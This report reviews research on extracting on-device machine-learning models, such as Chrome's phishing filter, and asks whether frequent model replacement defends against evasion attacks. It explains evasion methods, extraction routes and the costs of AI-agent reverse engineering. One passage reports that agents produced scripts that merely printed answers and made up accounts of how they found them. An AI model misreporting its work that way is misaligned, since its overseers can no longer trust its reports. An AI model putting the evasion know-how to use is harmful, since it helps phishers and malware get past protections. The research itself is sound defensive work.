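# Re-extracting a deployed model versus retraining it: what each side pays, and when frequent replacement works as a defence

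## What must each side redo when a deployed model is replaced?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that are fitted to many labelled examples during training. A vendor can keep such a model on its own servers and answer requests over the network, or it can put a copy on every customer's phone, browser, camera or car. A model stored and run on hardware the user controls is called an on-device model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, gives the usual reasons for choosing this option: answers come faster, and personal data stays on the device. But anyone who owns the device can reverse-engineer the model.

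The phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser is a useful running example because researchers extracted it and, after Google added a new kind of model, extracted that too. A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or online service to collect passwords. Google keeps a blocklist of known phishing addresses, but new pages go up faster than the list grows, so Chrome also checks pages as users visit them. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) traces how this check works. The browser periodically downloads two small models, each with its own thresholds. One scores the page's address, structure and wording, and the other scores its appearance. If a score exceeds a threshold, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google's servers, which examine it more closely and may add it to the blocklist. A page that stays under the thresholds therefore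 avoids both the warning and the closer examination.

### Copying the filter, and what the weights are good for

To score a page, the browser has to hold the model in memory in a form it can use. Encrypting the file on disk delays a copyist only until that moment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, accordingly describes two routes to extraction, meaning obtaining a working copy of a model. Some attackers unpack an app and search its files for model formats. Others let the app decrypt its own model and copy the result while it runs. (Physical measurements and large numbers of queries also work on some models.)

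In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) used a debugger to read 2,130 scoring rules and their weights from the early Chrome filter's memory. Google had disguised the features used in the rules, such as a particular word on the page, by storing only a hash of each one, a scrambled form that can't be directly reversed. Liang and colleagues hashed long lists of words and web addresses, looked for matches, and recovered about four-fifths of the features.

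The filter adds up the weights of all the rules that match a page to get a total z, then calculates a score of e^z / (1 + e^z). It treats a score of 0.5 or more as suspicious. An attacker who can read the rules can therefore look for terms with negative weights and add them to a page to lower its score. Liang and colleagues added six such terms to the text of an imitation Chase Bank login page, and its score fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784. That means z fell from about 6.6 to about −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per term. A phisher can print such terms in the background colour so that no visitor notices them.

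A neural network has no readable rules, but an attacker who holds its weights can compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel of an image, how much a small change in that pixel would raise or lower the score. By using the gradient to change the pixels in many small steps, the attacker can produce an image that looks almost the same to a person but that the model misclassifies. This is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights must estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute it on a substitute model and hope that the resulting image also fools the deployed one.

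In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that attacks built on substitute models succeeded 10.23% of the time, while attacks built on the real models succeeded 89.03% of the time with input changes a hundred times smaller. The 10.23% figure depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and an attacker who holds last month's version may have an unusually good substitute for this month's.

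An attacker usually needs to extract only one copy of a deployed model. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) reports that owners commonly send the same trained model file to every user. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that an input that fools the model on the attacker's own device fools the identical model on all the others. Popular software can have a very large number of users; Chrome had more than a billion by 2016.

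### One round, from release to replacement

**Release.** When a model runs on the public's devices, an attacker receives each new version when everyone else does. According to a comment in the source code of Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser periodically fetches its phishing-detection model from Google, and the model is assumed to change "at most every few hours". Google cannot send the model to the public without also sending it to any phisher who has installed the browser.

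In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) extracted a neural network that Google had added to judge screenshots. They searched the source code for likely function names, then ran the browser in debug mode and visited phishing pages to see which function loaded the model. Then they dumped the model, about 3 megabytes, from memory. They used memory rather than the file on disk partly because Google might have updated the model over the internet in the meantime, so their method already allowed for replacement.

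**Attack building.** The copied file was in a compact mobile format that does not support gradients, so Miao and colleagues first rebuilt it in one that does. Chrome shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before scoring it. The researchers computed a small altered image that the model would pass, solved for a full-size image that shrinks to it, and built a working page around the result. All 135 of their test pages got past the image classifier. Each page took an average of 10.7 minutes to make on an ordinary processor, mostly to solve for the full-size image.

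**Harm.** The attacker puts the pages online and collects passwords, but only the harm that the filter would otherwise have prevented counts. When Pourmohamad and colleagues visited 300 real phishing pages in May 2020, Chrome scored only 66% of them and recognised 14% of those. About nine in ten phishing pages therefore got through without any attack on the model. Google has improved the filter since then. In general, attackers have little reason to extract a weak filter, and the vendor has little to protect by replacing it.

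**Replacement** happens when the vendor ships a new version, and the round begins again. Rotation means replacing the model on a schedule, or after a leak, to spoil existing attacks. It is a kind of moving-target defence, which keeps changing what the attacker must know. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) argue for such defences on the grounds that a static model gives attackers the "advantage of time": they can buy one product, study it at leisure and then attack every other unit.

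Rotation works as a defence only if it changes the decision function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that the model computes. If a vendor only re-encrypts the same weights or moves them to another folder, every existing attack still works. Even an operating system update may leave a model unchanged. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's text-message filter on an old iPhone running iOS 16.7 with files on a test device running iOS 26.1, and found four model files identical byte for byte. Apple can send out some models separately, but it can replace those built into the operating system only when it updates the system. The analysis below assumes that a new version reaches users promptly, although old ones linger on some devices.

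### Who repeats what

Neither side starts from nothing each time. For a filter like Chrome's, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Redo for each version | Usually keep from the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Gather fresh examples, retrain, check for missed attacks and false alarms, set thresholds, convert to the device format, ship | Training code, most of the labelled data, the update channel |
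| Attacker | Copy the new model, convert it, rebuild the inputs, test them on the live filter | Knowledge of where the model loads, conversion and attack code, the original phishing pages |

The defender has to do more than retrain the model. Pourmohamad and colleagues saw Google's threshold for the text-based model move from 0.5 to about 0.9, then to 0.2, then back to 0.5 as new versions arrived, so someone had to recalibrate it. Releases can also go wrong, and Chromium's code includes a signal that Google's server can send to make browsers delete a bad model.

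The attacker probably has to find the function that loads the model only once, at least until Google rewrites that part of the browser. The features that Liang and colleagues decoded can probably be reused too. If Google had changed only the weights and kept the features, the decoded list would have stayed valid and the attacker would have needed only the new weights. Moving to a different kind of model, as Google did when it added the screenshot classifier, makes more of the attacker's earlier work useless, but it also takes the defender more work than a routine retrain.

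Seven quantities describe the contest:

- **R**, the rotation cost, is what the defender pays to retrain, validate and ship one new version.
- **X**, the re-attack cost, is what the attacker pays per new version to extract it and build working attacks. It includes re-extraction, which is extraction by someone who has already extracted an earlier version.
- **L**, the attack lag, is the time from the release of a version to the first working attack on it.
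- **T**, the rotation interval, is the time between one version and the next.
- **V**, the attacker's gain, is what a working attack earns the attacker per day.
- **H**, the defender's harm, is what that attack costs the defender per day.
- **c**, the carry-over, is the share of an old attack's effect that survives on the new version with no further work.

V and H can differ widely. A phisher may sell a stolen password for very little, while its owner and the bank spend far more putting things right. Carry-over is also easy to confuse with reusable skill. Miao and colleagues found that the 2016 technique of adding and removing features still beat the text-based model in Chrome. Being able to reuse the technique lowers X, but the result would count towards c only if the 2016 pages themselves still got past the model unchanged.

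### What rotation cannot take back

A copied model can help someone fool the filter, which is the harm discussed so far, but it can also be valuable in itself. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of model protection in mobile apps, points out that a company can steal a competitor's model and reuse it instead of training its own. RAND's *Model Extraction* lists imitation products among the uses of a stolen model, along with a "training range" where attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original.

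Rotation affects these harms very differently. An evasion attack depends on the target staying the same, so a new version can make it useless immediately. A thief who wants the model's abilities has a copy that works as well after the update as before, and it loses value only to the extent that the newer version is better. An update also can't take back whatever the old weights reveal about the people in the training data. A vendor mainly worried about theft can therefore expect very little from rotation, and may even harm itself, since each release gives thieves the latest improvements to copy.

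Research on defences focuses more on model theft than on evasion, the threat at issue in the argument about rotation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences they reviewed protect intellectual property. None addressed adversarial attacks, their term for inputs that fool a model, although about a third of the attack papers did.

### The argument under test

Stated as premises, the case against frequent rotation runs as follows.

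1. A new version spoils the attacks built against the old one. (Tested in "How much of the old attack survives a new version?")
2. The attacker can extract the new version too. (Tested in "What does it cost to extract the next version?")
3. Extracting it and rebuilding the attacks costs far less than retraining, so X is much smaller than R. (The extraction section supplies part of X. "What does it cost to retrain, validate and ship a version?" supplies R, and "Can a defender change the model without a full retrain?" looks for ways to lower it.)
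4. Therefore frequent rotation burdens the defender more than the attacker. (Tested in "At what costs does rotation pay?" and, against history, in "What happened when products were re-issued and broken again?")

Defenders prefer the first premise. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) bases its moving-target defence on the observation that an attack on a fixed model keeps working indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues call retraining "the only effective but costly solution" to attacks that spread between identical devices, so they accept the first premise and half of the third.

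Overlapping teams at the same university have published conflicting advice about retraining the Chrome filter. In 2016 Liang and colleagues dismissed retraining as very expensive once somebody has cracked the classifier, because the adversary can always construct an input that evades the current version. In 2023 Miao and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, recommended that Google update the weights periodically instead of keeping them fixed for long. Their evidence was a small trial in which they retrained the image classifier on 50 of their evasive pages, and it then caught all of the other 85. But they had built those 85 pages against the old weights, so the trial supports premise 1 but does not test premises 2 and 3. A filter that flagged every page would also have caught all 85, and they give no false-alarm rate for the retrained model to rule this out.

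There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4. A low X relative to R shows who spends more per version, but an attacker's decision to continue doesn't depend on what the defender spends. Suppose a new version costs the vendor $100,000 and costs a phisher $2,000 to attack, and the phisher can earn only $1,500 before the next version arrives. The phisher would lose $500 by attacking it, even though the vendor spent 50 times as much. Whether the vendor should pay $100,000 for that result depends on the harm it prevents, so V, H, L and T matter as much as the ratio of X to R.

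## What does it cost to extract the next version?

Much of the work in a first extraction is finding out where the product keeps its model, what format the file uses and how to get past any protection. A routine retrain changes none of these, so the same script may well copy the new model. If the vendor also changes the protection, the attacker has to redo part of the investigation.

The cost of repeating an extraction also depends on whether the attacker works from the app's files, its memory while it runs, physical measurements of the chip, or queries to the model.

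### Files and memory

Many vendors don't protect their models. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023 and used a tool that unpacks apps to search them for models. It found 16,500 models, of which only about 3,000 were unique, because many apps contain the same ones. The tool could read 48.8% of all models as plain files, but only 33.8% of the unique ones. The readable share rose over the four years, although researchers had been publicising the problem since 2019.

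The gap between 48.8% and 33.8% implies that the readable models were more widely shared, appearing about eight times each on average, compared with about four for the rest. A model that appears in many apps is often a free, off-the-shelf one that nobody needs to steal. The readable share may therefore be below a third among models that a vendor would bother to rotate.

When a model is readable, extracting the next version takes almost no effort. The attacker downloads the updated app and runs the tool again. The copied file may be in a format that blocks gradient calculations, as Chrome's was, but converting it can be automated too. Zhou, Gao and colleagues, whose white-box tests appear in the previous section, automatically converted 92.6% of 244 models in TFLite, the most common mobile format. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar converter from the format's published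 specification, so the same software handles every model in that format. Their tool extracts a model from an app, adds a hidden ownership mark and rebuilds the app with the marked model. It completed all these steps on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%), so extraction alone worked on at least that many.

Encryption prevents attackers from taking a usable model directly from the app's files, and it puts little burden on the vendor. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Some developers undo this protection by shipping the key inside the app. Even when they don't, an attacker can still try to copy the decrypted model from memory.

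Nayan and colleagues tried this approach on ten encrypted models, chosen at random from 27 in formats their tool could handle, and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or an account at a local bank. The tool also had trouble locating the start and end of a model in memory. Huang and colleagues did better with the same approach in a small pilot, though it still failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. They then extended it to fill in information missing from some of the copies.

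Most of these obstacles arise only in the first extraction. A phisher who has opened the bank account doesn't need another one for the next version. Nayan and colleagues conclude that memory extraction doesn't work on a large scale. That limits a thief who wants thousands of different models, but extracting every version of one model is a much easier problem, which neither trial tested. Chrome's model is easier still to extract, because the browser's code is public and it runs the model on any page the attacker chooses to visit.

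### Measurements and queries

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it processes, so an attacker with a probe near the chip can work out parts of a model without reading the chip's memory. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviews these attacks. The attacks generally assume that the attacker can get close to the device, that the device has no countermeasures, and that the attacker has an identical device to practise on. Anyone who buys two units of the product has both the access and the practice device. However, the methods depend heavily on the platform, so experience with one type of chip may not help much with another.

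Much of this research is of limited use for re-extraction. About a dozen of the attacks in the review recover only the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the model's layers. A routine retrain usually keeps the architecture, so the attacker already knows it. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker recover the weights, but the weights are harder to recover and the attacker has to measure them again for every version. In simulations by Horváth and colleagues, errors in one layer spread to others and made current methods inefficient.

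Nayan and colleagues tested two tools that infer models from memory activity, a related source of leaks that doesn't always need a probe. They reproduced the published results of one tool, but it failed on real-world models, and its predictors need retraining for different devices. They couldn't run the other because it supported only four outdated types of hardware.

An attacker can copy a model without access to its weights by feeding it many inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute to give the same ones. When a model runs on a server, its owner can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. On the attacker's own phone, queries are nearly free. Nayan and colleagues use 10,000 queries as an example of an efficient attack, which would take about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second per query. They suggest that a defender might notice the extra power use, but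 this seems more likely to expose an attack on a victim's phone than on one the attacker owns.

For each version, the attacker must send the queries and train the substitute again. Training time grows with the number of queries, the size of the network and the number of passes over the data. Starting from a copy of the previous version should reduce both the queries and the training time, although none of these studies measured by how much.

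The extracted substitute is also less useful than a true copy. Nayan and colleagues trained substitutes that reached 92% to 94% accuracy with the test tool's own data. They found only eight real-world models in the format that the tool supports, and it couldn't load any of them. Even a substitute that is accurate on ordinary inputs may not reveal which small changes fool the original, which is what an evader needs to know. Vendors can also reduce a substitute's accuracy by having the model give wrong answers to unusual inputs. In one published test, this cut accuracy to 14.3%, though an attacker can avoid much of the effect by using realistic inputs.

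| Route | Pay once | Pay again for each version | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Find the model, get a converter | Download the update, rerun the tool | 33.8% of about 3,000 unique models readable |
| Memory | Get the app to run the model, find the decrypted copy | Run the app, copy the memory | None of 10 in one trial, just over half in another |
| Physical measurement | Buy equipment and a spare device, learn the architecture | Measure the weights | Works in laboratories, on particular chips |
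| Queries | Collect inputs, write the training code | Send the queries, train a substitute | 92–94% accuracy in the laboratory, no result on real-world models |

### Which protections make the attacker pay again

File encryption mostly raises the cost of the first extraction. Once the attacker knows where the decrypted copy appears, the next version will normally appear there as well. (Whether re-encrypting the same weights has any value as a form of rotation is a question for a later section.)

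Compiling a model used to be a better defence against re-extraction. Some vendors turn a model into machine code, which leaves no model file to find. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroDeX* that the best earlier tool for reversing this, BTD, needed a separately trained recogniser for each compiler version and was inaccurate when the version changed. A vendor that updated its compiler would therefore have made new work for the attacker, perhaps without meaning to. Li and colleagues' own tool uses a language model to interpret the code and doesn't need to know the compiler version. It rebuilt 88 compiled models almost exactly.

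It did less well on eight quantised models, whose weights the vendor had rounded to make the models smaller and faster. On average, the rebuilt versions' first choice was right 72% of the time (top-1 accuracy). Rebuilding a quantised model also takes some training data and a training run, and the attacker would have to repeat the run for each version. Vendors often quantise models anyway, so they may get this protection without extra work.

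Secure hardware could make repeat extraction much harder. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that the device's owner can't access, even with control of the operating system. If the whole model ran inside it, the attacker couldn't read the weights from files or memory and would have to use measurements or queries, which take more work to repeat. But secure memory is slow and too small for large models.

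Engineers have tried to get around this by splitting the work. The secure part keeps the true weights W and releases a disguised version, O(W). The ordinary processor does the heavy multiplication of the input X by O(W), and the secure part converts the result back into XW. Removing the disguise must take little computation, which limits how well it can hide the weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several leading schemes combine the same few operations, such as reordering the columns of W, rescaling them and adding simple masks. Doubling the column (3, 4), for example, gives (6, 8), which hides the values but keeps the direction. Since vendors often start from a public model and adjust it, an attacker can use the similar columns in the public model to help undo the disguise. The team's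 attack produced close copies of models protected by the earlier schemes. When they used a stronger disguise of their own, the attack did about as well as an attacker with queries alone, but they didn't test the disguise against an attack designed to defeat it.

These schemes usually refresh the disguise every few rounds so that the attacker can't learn much from any one version. Refreshing it without changing the weights helps the attack by Zhou and colleagues, because the attacker can combine the different views of the same model. New weights should force the attacker to start collecting again, though the public model would stay useful to the attacker as long as the vendor kept building on it. This is one of the few cases where retraining might noticeably raise the cost of extraction as well as spoil attacks built on the old copy.

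A vendor can also vary the protection itself, so that a script written for one release fails on the next. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built 44 protections partly for this purpose. For example, some of the code that unlocks a program runs on a custom virtual machine that differs from build to build. They accept that a device's owner can eventually see what its processor executes, whatever the protection, so they aim to make this expensive each time and hard to reuse. The expense now depends largely on AI agents.

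### What AI agents have done to the price

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form. It used to take hours or days of a specialist's time, but AI agents can now do some of it for a few dollars.

Spence and colleagues measured this with SRE-Bench, a set of 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines of code, which they wrote from scratch so that no AI model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs in different ways, with and without protection, to produce 262 binaries with six tasks each. An agent fully solves a binary if it completes all six tasks. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) gives results by program type for models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table averages Spence and colleagues' single-attempt results for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which ran without safeguards or a budget limit.

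| Type of program (number of binaries) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols (64) | 66% | 38% | 11% | 95% |
| File formats (64) | 44% | 6% | 0% | over 99% |
| Games (64) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Malware (64) | 8% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| Firmware (6) | 83% | 67% | 33% | 100% |

Part of Astra's lead comes from the more generous conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate also rose, from about 31% to 56%, when it ran without the restrictions.

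In the public setting, GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary, and fully solved 149 of the 181 that produced a gradable result. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $42.50 and 88 minutes, and solved 80 of 254. That works out to about $16 per solved binary for Astra and $135 for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because it produced no gradable result on any of the games, which Sol attempted and never fully solved. Even so, the cost per solved binary fell substantially from Sol to Astra.

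Protection still helps, but much less against Astra, the best model. With the build held fixed, protection cut Sol's average score from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10. The cost per completed task rose by a factor of 3.4 for Sol, from $6.52 to $22.39, and by a factor of 1.5 for Astra, from $2.15 to $3.18. At those rates, six tasks on protected programs would cost about $134 with Sol and $19 with Astra.

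Attackers can't always get these prices, because the public versions of the strongest models often refuse this kind of work. These refusals are the main reason Astra produced so few gradable results. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), another model had to step in for Fable on 195 of the 262 binaries. Counting those as failures lowers Fable's score from 22.9% to 10.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash produced a gradable result on every binary for about 50 cents each, but fully solved only two. Refusals probably protect vendors more than some of the technical measures do, but only until a capable model that doesn't refuse this work becomes available.

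One small comparison in the same study comes closer to re-extraction. Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 a version of the public compression program gzip with about 200 lines changed. Both models solved all eight builds, for $2 to $3 each and in about ten minutes. The benchmark's own compression program, which was unfamiliar to them, cost $24 to $31 and took more than an hour and a half, and GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight builds. Modified gzip resembles a new release in that most of the program is already familiar to the attacker. The analogy is loose, because the models' familiarity with gzip came from training and the unfamiliar program was also harder. Still, the comparison suggests that a re-extraction could cost around a tenth as much as a first extraction, even when the old script no longer works.

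### When the defender changes the lock

Spence and colleagues compared protected programs with unprotected ones. Two smaller trials looked more closely at how agents respond to particular protections.

In Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a tiny program that checks a password and asked it to recover the password without running the program. They made 22 versions, one an undisguised control and the others disguised in different ways with an academic tool called Tigress. Two runs hung. The model solved 8 of the other 20 versions (40%), including the control, at a reported average of $2.39 per success, though the individual costs listed average about $2.03. Failures cost $4.83 on average, so an attacker would spend nearly $10 per success with failures included. The model solved none of the seven versions that used several layers of disguise.

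The researchers then turned six of the disguises that the model had beaten up to their strongest settings, and the model beat all six again. For most of them, the cost barely changed or rose by about half, but for one it rose 4.5 times (from $1.47 to $6.60). Adding a different kind of protection therefore seems to work better than strengthening one that the attacker can already beat.

The result most relevant to rotation came from a disguise the researchers wrote themselves, with Claude's help, which scattered the password check among 3,000 similar-looking functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, because every function used the same pattern of instructions and a single search revealed how they fitted together. The researchers studied how the model had done it, then varied the pattern and added decoys. The model failed to solve the second version after 46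 minutes and $8.83.

Here a defender changed the protection in response to a successful attack, and the attacker's old shortcut stopped working. Elastic Security Labs developed this disguise and two others in a project that took only a week. AI can reduce the work of changing a protection as well as the work of breaking it, a possibility that the argument against rotation leaves out. But the model in these trials could not run the program, whereas a real attacker can run the app on a phone. The researchers expect defences that rely on the model's inability to run code to weaken as agents get tools for doing so.

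Quarkslab, a security company, tested agents that could run code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and later Claude Opus 5. It gave them a series of protected programs and told them to recover hidden text and write a script that could do so on its own. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average. The agents extracted the code that decoded the text, ran it separately and collected the result, without ever undoing a protection.

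Complicated code may do little to hide a model, because an agent can ignore code that it doesn't need to understand. Similarly, someone who copies the weights from memory doesn't have to know how the app decrypted them.

The scripts were less reliable than the answers. Several were supposed to extract the text from the program but only printed an answer that the agent had found in some other way, and in some runs the agent had made up its account of how it found the answer. A script with the answer written into it is useless on the next version, so an attacker who trusted it would have to pay for the investigation again. A copied model is easy to check, because it should give the same scores as the app on the same inputs. Agents that sometimes fail are more useful when the attacker can spot the failures, which favours extraction. With GPT-6 Astra, Spence and colleagues found at least one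 correct solution in four attempts on 99.2% of binaries, but they needed a private grader to tell which one it was.

### How far these prices carry over

All of these tests are proxies for extracting a deployed model, since none of SRE-Bench's tasks asks for a neural network's weights and the other trials used small programs containing a password or some text. Models stronger than most of those tested have since come out, so these prices probably overstate the current cost. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compared AI agents with human reverse engineers on two small puzzles, warns that good results on such puzzles don't show that agents can handle all security tasks.

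The estimate could be too high or too low. A benchmark task usually requires the agent to understand a program's logic, whereas an extractor only has to find a block of numbers and copy it. But an extractor may also have to open a bank account, register a phone number or get a camera to run its model at the right moment, which the agents in these tests didn't have to do.

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of what it costs to extract the next version of a model. That would mean extracting a model from a real product, waiting for the vendor to replace it, extracting it again and recording the hours and dollars each time. The closest figure for labour comes from Nayan and colleagues, who gave two graduate students up to a week to get each published tool working. But that is a limit on initial setup, so it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to use a tool again.

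Nobody has measured the extraction part of X, so any figure for it is a rough guess. After a routine retrain, extracting a model from plain files or ordinary memory probably takes the attacker a few minutes of computer time and perhaps an hour of attention. If the update breaks the script, the benchmark prices suggest a cost between $10 and a few hundred dollars, depending on the protection and on which AI model the attacker can use. That would be a small part of the $2,000 re-attack cost in the earlier example. For a model that runs entirely inside secure hardware, there is too little evidence for even a rough guess.

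Extraction also adds to the attack lag, L, and here its duration matters more than its price. Rerunning a script takes minutes, and the agents that succeeded usually needed less than two hours. If a vendor ships a new model every week, extraction would take up very little of that week. For rotation to keep attackers out longer, most of the delay has to come from rebuilding the attacks.

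## How much of the old attack survives a new version?

After copying the new version, the attacker still needs inputs that fool it. How much work this takes depends on how hard it is to build such an input from scratch and how many of the old ones still work.

### Building an attack on copied weights

Attacks on image classifiers are usually quick to generate, because a slightly altered image is still a valid image and the attacker can follow the gradient freely. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), researchers with the weights of SafetyCore, an Android component that flags sensitive images, attacked it with projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes to generate a batch of attacks on image classifiers and test them against dozens of possible replacements. Even the complete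 phishing pages that Miao and colleagues built for Chrome took 10.7 minutes each.

The attacker can reuse most of the set-up too. *SoK* describes a tool called TIM that converts the model and recovers the app's code for preparing inputs, so after a routine retrain the attacker only has to run TIM again.

Malware is harder to alter, because a changed byte can stop a program from working. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a malicious program has a limited set of working variants, and a detector may catch them all, leaving no possible attack whatever the attacker's budget. Checking that variants still work also takes time. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each sample for up to 300 seconds and found that the altered malware kept its original function in 89% of cases. *LLMalMorph* (2025), which used language models to rewrite malware, counts the hours people spend debugging each variant as part of the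 effort.

Some attacks of this kind still take little effort. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, which Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and choose a specialised scanner for it. Google had published the weights it was running, so nobody had to extract them. The team made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes. They kept each file valid by altering only bytes that its format ignores, such as comments. This required a separate procedure for each file type, but the procedures would still work after Magika was retrained. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a method that evades an Android malware detector after 77 queries on average, where earlier methods needed more than 1,000.

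The model is often only one of several checks. To get a malicious file through Gmail, Nasr and colleagues also had to remove the file extension and pick malware that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise. In *PhantomCall* (2026), malware altered to fool particular machine-learning classifiers got past three commercial antivirus products only 14% to 18% of the time, because those products also check features that the alterations don't change. These other checks make a first attack harder, but an attacker who has beaten them doesn't have to do so again when the vendor replaces only the model.

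Attacks on cameras have to survive printing, distance and changing light. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) calls stickers and posters on road signs low-cost, but says earlier studies tested them mostly on academic models, so their effect on commercial systems was largely unclear. Replacing the model is inconvenient for these attackers because, if the new version ignores a sticker, they have to print another and go back to the sign.

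### Why old attacks carry over

Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories, so an input pushed just across one model's boundary is often across the other's too.

Vendors often run a large model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) tested 19 networks to see whether the small model makes the large one easier to fool. With no related model, an attacker needed about 2,560 to 3,050 queries per image on average and still failed on most images. With a quantised copy, the attacker needed only about 12 to 14 queries and always succeeded. A pruned copy, with the least important weights deleted, was about as useful on one of the two image sets, but on the other the attacker needed about 600 queries and succeeded 88% of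 the time. The paper puts the increase in vulnerability at up to 100 times, though its averages for quantised copies imply about 200.

The danger was greater when the old and new models were more similar. If the new model had the same architecture but was trained from scratch, the old model still helped the attacker, who needed about 650 to 860 queries. The similarity between the two models' gradients was the best predictor of the danger.

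In a rotation, the old version serves as the published relative. Query counts matter less here, since queries on one's own phone are nearly free, but Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that use no queries. They divided the accuracy lost to inputs built on the relative by the accuracy lost to inputs built on the target. This ratio is very close to carry-over, c, as defined earlier. When the two models had been trained separately, the ratio for a strong attack was 0.66 on one set of images and 0.74 on another. When one model was fine-tuned from the other's weights, the ratio stayed near 1.0 even after 200 passes over the data. A vendor that updates its model by fine-tuning may therefore leave nearly every strong attack working.

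The team found less carry-over with Google's AutoML than with Amazon's SageMaker Edge. SageMaker Edge produced device models that were functionally identical to the server ones, so attacks transferred almost perfectly. AutoML's device model gave the attacker almost no help, partly because the team could only approximate its gradients and because the server accepted only whole-number pixel values, which rounds away small changes.

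Nasr and colleagues tested something closer to a routine retrain. They retrained Magika from a different random starting point and tested whether files built to fool one model also fooled the other. With 10 changed bytes, the success rate fell from 90% to 35%, so c is about 0.39. An attacker could recover most of that drop by training several more models and building files that fooled all of them.

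*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training, which hardens a model by adding attack inputs to its training data, makes attacks built on that model transfer better to other models. A vendor that hardens one version this way may therefore help attackers build attacks that work against the next. Attackers also have reason to keep inputs that failed against the old version. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), roughly 2% to 6% of inputs failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one, even though the new model was more robust on average.

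*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that programs crafted to evade one malware detector generally did worse against others. But two versions of one product are usually more alike than two rival products, so attacks probably carry over better between updates than this suggests. Physical attacks can survive updates too. *Beyond Crash* (2026) imitated a car's software update by building an adversarial patch on one driving model and using it against another with a different design, both before and after fine-tuning. The patch scored 100% on one measure of success, and on the other did about as well as when the attacker knew the target's weights.

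### Neo: making the versions differ on purpose

If ordinary retraining leaves too many attacks working, a vendor can try to make each version different in a way that exposes old attacks. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) describe Neo, a system they built to do this. Neo is designed for models on servers, where an intruder steals the model, the owner notices and replaces it with a new version, and the intruder may later steal that one too.

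Neo trains every version from scratch on the same real data, but each time adds a different set of irrelevant images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic artificial images. One version might learn to label one kind of generated image "cat" and another kind "ship", while the next version learns different kinds under those labels. The versions then classify ordinary pictures similarly but differ on other inputs, which tend to include the ones used in attacks.

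These differences alone provide little protection. Attacks that worked 97.2% of the time on the stolen versions still worked 86.6% of the time on the next version. Most of the protection comes from a filter that runs alongside the new model.

The filter relies on the fact that an attacker fits an input very closely to the stolen version. Suppose the new version gives an input some label with probability p_new, and stolen version j gives the same label probability p_j. Neo compares the models' losses, where a model's loss is −ln p, and takes the largest gap:

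Δ = max over j of (ln p_j − ln p_new)

This is the logarithm of a ratio. The filter blocks an input if any stolen version is much more confident about the label than the new version is. For ordinary pictures the versions roughly agree, so Δ is near zero. The owner sets the cut-off by running ordinary pictures through the filter and choosing how many false alarms to accept.

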